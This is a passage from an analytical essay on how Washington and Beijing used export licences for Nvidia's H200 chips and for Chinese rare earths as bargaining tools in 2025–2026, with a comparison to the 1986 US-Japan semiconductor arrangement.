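Here *b* is the benefit of using the H200, *s* is the benefit of the best substitute, and *c* is what Beijing thinks it loses by letting the chip in, such as an order for Huawei or some independence from American software. If the result is zero or less, Washington has nothing to trade. The figures below are invented.

| Best substitute | *b* | *s* | *c* | Value of the licence |
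|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rented Nvidia chip in Malaysia | 100 | 90 | 20 | None |
| A Huawei chip with a long waiting list | 100 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| A better Huawei chip, in stock | 100 | 85 | 20 | None |

### How refusal and shortage changed the value

By May 2026 Washington had licensed hundreds of thousands of chips, but Beijing had not let any in. Washington would have gained nothing in a negotiation by offering more licences, and threatening to withdraw the unused ones would have put very little pressure on Beijing.

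The refusal also made Beijing's approval something it could trade, because Nvidia wanted the sales. The approval was not worth much, though, because these sales were such a small part of Nvidia's revenue. The Treasury collects its duty before the chips leave the United States, so Beijing's approval would bring Washington more money only by encouraging Nvidia to resume the shipments it stopped in November.

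A chip shortage in China could strengthen Washington's position. In October, sellers on the mainland were reportedly asking more than $100,000 per H200, including its share of the server, compared with about $27,000 for the chip alone from Nvidia. Assuming the duty and the rest of the server add $20,000 per chip, a company that could import at Nvidia's price would save more than $50,000 a chip, or over $500 million on 10,000 chips. That gives Alibaba or ByteDance a strong reason to press officials for approval. But the savings would go to the companies, so they would help Washington in a negotiation only if the companies could persuade Beijing to approve imports.

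They may have done so to some extent, since Beijing let selected companies apply from July. But Chinese officials still controlled the quantity, and the American licences already existed, so Beijing could relieve the worst shortages without giving Washington anything in return.

The November 2026 US rule on foreign data centres probably made an H200 licence more valuable by making the main substitute, renting chips abroad, harder. But it also gave Beijing fresh evidence that Washington could cut off computing power at short notice, which makes depending on American chips look riskier to Beijing.

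### China's export licences for rare earths

China can also bargain with export licences, because it refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Small amounts of two of them, dysprosium or terbium, help magnets keep their strength at high temperatures, so carmakers and missile makers need them.

In April 2025, two days after Trump announced large tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earth metals and magnets containing them. Manufacturers elsewhere soon ran short, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago plant for a week in May. Washington responded with its own export controls, including on chip-design software. The two governments agreed in London in June to ease these measures, and Washington moved to allow H20 sales the next month. This sequence is the best evidence that an AI chip licence has served as a concession, though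 China's Commerce Ministry denied having asked for the H20.

The dispute started again that autumn. On 29 September BIS issued its affiliates rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any business at least half owned by listed companies. Ten days later China announced much wider controls. It added five metals to its control list and, for the first time, claimed authority over goods made in other countries. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain magnets and other products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. Goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology would need one too.

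China's rules on foreign goods closely resemble two American ones. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product needs an American licence if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent. The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology, even if they contain no American parts, and Washington has used it since 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. China's threshold was much lower than the usual American one. A $10 magnet made in Germany would need a Chinese licence if it contained one cent's worth of Chinese dysprosium, whereas under a 25 per cent rule it would need one only if it contained more than $2.50 worth. For the most advanced chips, however, Washington sets no minimum share.

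Under China's October rules, officials would also review case by case any exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, for the most advanced memory, or for AI research with potential military uses. They could thus have delayed materials for the factories that make Nvidia's chips.

Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff, and negotiators then met in Kuala Lumpur. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended the October controls and the United States suspended the affiliates rule, each for a year. Washington had departed from Raimondo's principle by suspending a security control as part of a trade deal. China gave up less than the headlines suggested. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that exporters still need the licences China introduced in April 2025.

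Rare earths gave Beijing more leverage than the H200 gave Washington, because American manufacturers wanted the metals and their government did not stop them from buying. China could cause a shortage just by refusing export licenses. Beijing was already keeping most H200 chips out when Washington offered them.

### When the suspensions fell due

The truce came up for renewal in November 2026, and both governments extended it for only two months. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, Global Times, 2026) describes a video call on 6 November between Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer. BIS extended its suspension of the affiliates rule to 10 January 2027, as DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also reports. On 9 November China did the same for its October 2025 controls, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new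 rare earth controls until January* (2026).

A week later BIS issued the rule on foreign data centres. China's Foreign Ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, as reported in the Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

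China could easily have carried out that threat. The 2025 suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. On 24 November the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension until 27 January, though it kept a separate ban on exports for American military use (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)). China did not respond to the new chip rule by cutting off these metals, perhaps because it was honouring an earlier promise or saving the ban for a more serious dispute.

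### What the leaders said about chips in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November without producing a public agreement on AI chips. Greer had denied any discussion of chip controls at the Beijing summit in May. But according to Fudan University's account, after the summit Trump first told reporters that the H200 "didn't come up", then that it "did come up" and that "something could happen on that". Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who had also been in Beijing, said afterwards that it would be "dumb" to sell leading technology to a country that could copy it and overtake the United States.

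The September summit in Washington launched a dialogue on AI but left technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Most of the bargaining concerned other goods. Bessent said China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tons of soybeans but was behind on $17 billion of other farm products, and American officials complained that rare-earth deliveries were falling short (*Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington*).

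When the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The rule on foreign data centres took effect the same day. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) noted that China's official summary mentioned neither chip controls nor rare earths.

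Most analysts quoted in that article thought Xi had gained more from the meetings. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group (not the essayist of the same name) said China had won an easing of the technology embargo, while the United States had "gained nothing" strategically. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said China had learned to keep its promises "step by step". Holding something back lets Beijing respond if Washington becomes tougher.

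But Beijing also wants things that only Washington can give. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quotes Alicia García Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, as saying China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". Beijing's ability to refuse H200 chips does not extend to US rules about data centres in Malaysia or bans on chipmaking equipment. Washington's strongest offer may therefore be to hold off on new restrictions, which does not require Beijing's approval.

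### Control of networks, and the search for substitutes

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks of finance, information and production tend to run through a few central points. A government with legal authority over one of these points can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). The government also needs the officials and laws to use that authority.

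Both effects appear in chip and rare-earth licensing, which gives each government information about the other country's industry as well as the power to refuse. BIS asks exporters to list the likely remote users of an H200, and companies applying for Chinese rare-earth licences have complained that officials demand details of their customers and production. The theory is less useful for explaining what happens when a country blocks its own companies from the network, as Beijing did with the H200. Doing so hurts the country, but it leaves Washington with less that it can threaten to withhold.

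*The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 essay by Farrell and Newman, treats the London agreement of June 2025 as a turning point because the United States was now subject to methods it had long used on others. The rare-earth dispute fits that account well. Once each government can seriously damage the other, either may hesitate to start, which helps explain why they have renewed the truce even while adding restrictions elsewhere.

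The main objection to using such power is that it drives the other side to find substitutes. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), by Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, models this problem. In the model, a country's power rises disproportionately as it nears control of the whole supply, so a fairly small alternative source can remove much of that power.

Rare earths have already provided one test of this objection. China restricted exports in 2010 during a dispute with Japan, and Japan then financed the Australian producer Lynas, recycled more and redesigned products. Over the following decade, its dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent. The United States began something similar in July 2025, when the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in the American producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum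 price for ten years. But the objection has limits, since 15 years after the dispute with Japan, China still had enough control over rare earths to stop a car plant in Chicago.

China has responded to American controls by buying and improving Huawei's chips, with software help from DeepSeek. Suspending a control does little to slow such efforts. A carmaker that knows the rare-earth rules could return in January still has a reason to buy magnets elsewhere, and a Chinese developer that lost the H20 in 2025 has a reason to keep working with Huawei even when officials let it import H200s. Both governments' controls may therefore give them less bargaining power in the future, even if the controls are suspended now.

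### The 1986 arrangement with Japan

The United States once got a foreign government to accept a numerical target for chip imports. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies dominated the memory chip market, and American manufacturers accused them of selling below cost abroad while keeping foreign chips out of Japan. Under the Semiconductor Arrangement of September 1986, Japan agreed to monitor export prices and help foreign companies sell more chips in Japan. A confidential side letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years, up from about 9 per cent.

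Washington treated the 20 per cent figure as a commitment, while Tokyo said it had only acknowledged a hope. In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, citing prices and market access. The foreign share had reached only about 14 per cent when the first agreement expired in 1991. A second agreement moved the deadline to the end of 1992, and the share reached 20.2 per cent in the last quarter of that year. It slipped back in 1993, then rose well past the target.

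Economists disagreed about the cause. Laura Tyson, later President Clinton's chief economic adviser, argued in *Who's Bashing Whom?* (1992) that American pressure had helped to open the market. Sceptics could point to the exchange rate, since a $10 chip cost a Japanese buyer about 2,400 yen in mid-1985 and about 1,270 in 1992. Japanese demand was also shifting from televisions and video recorders towards personal computers, whose processors came mainly from American companies. The arrangement's price floors also contributed to a sharp rise in memory prices, which hurt American computer makers and helped South Korean producers such as Samsung.

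Washington wanted Japan to buy more and had no security reason to limit the sales. In the H200 case, both Washington and Beijing restrict the trade, and Beijing's number is a ceiling on imports. Washington could also threaten Japan with tariffs at fairly low risk, because Japan depended on the United States for defence and had no leverage comparable to China's rare earths.

Even so, the target was useful because officials could compare sales with an agreed figure every quarter, although they argued about how to calculate it. The H200 trade has no such figure. To create one, Beijing would have to promise to admit a certain number of chips and Washington to license them, and each would lose the freedom to use its refusal in the next dispute.

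### Whether the rules have settled

The table lists the main changes by either government since August 2025. It dates Beijing's unpublished measures by when the press reported them.

| Date | Government | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Washington | Agreed to license the H20, which it had restricted in April | Looser |
| August–September 2025 | Beijing | Discouraged H20 purchases and stopped orders for the RTX Pro 6000D | Tighter |
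| September 2025 | Washington | Issued the affiliates rule | Tighter |
| October 2025 | Beijing | Extended rare-earth licensing to foreign goods | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Both | Suspended the affiliates rule and the October rare-earth controls | Looser |
| November 2025 | Beijing | Barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres | Tighter |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Washington | Opened the H200 to case-by-case review | Looser |
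| Early and mid-January 2026 | Beijing | Paused H200 orders, then blocked the chip at customs | Tighter |
| Late January 2026 | Beijing | Approved more than 400,000 H200s in principle | Looser |
| July 2026 | Beijing | Let selected companies apply for limited numbers | Looser |
| August 2026 | Beijing | Told companies to keep most licensed chips outside the mainland | Tighter |
| Early November 2026 | Both | Extended the suspensions to January 2027 | Unchanged |
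| Mid-November 2026 | Washington | Restricted chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

That is 12 changes in 16 months, not counting the extension. Some measures lasted only weeks, including the affiliates rule, which was in force for about six. China suspended its rules on foreign goods before most of them took effect.

The American procedure for direct H200 sales has been fairly stable since January 2026, and Beijing's became more regular after July, when companies at least knew how to apply. But buyers still can't learn in advance from either process how many chips they will get or how long permission will last.

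Companies also can't plan as far ahead. The 2025 truce lasted a year, but the November extension lasts two months. TSMC needs about three months to make a chip, so a chip it started on the day of the extension would not be finished before the truce expired. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, and Reuters expects any further extension to wait until then. If they don't agree on one, both the affiliates rule and China's controls on foreign goods could return after 10 January.
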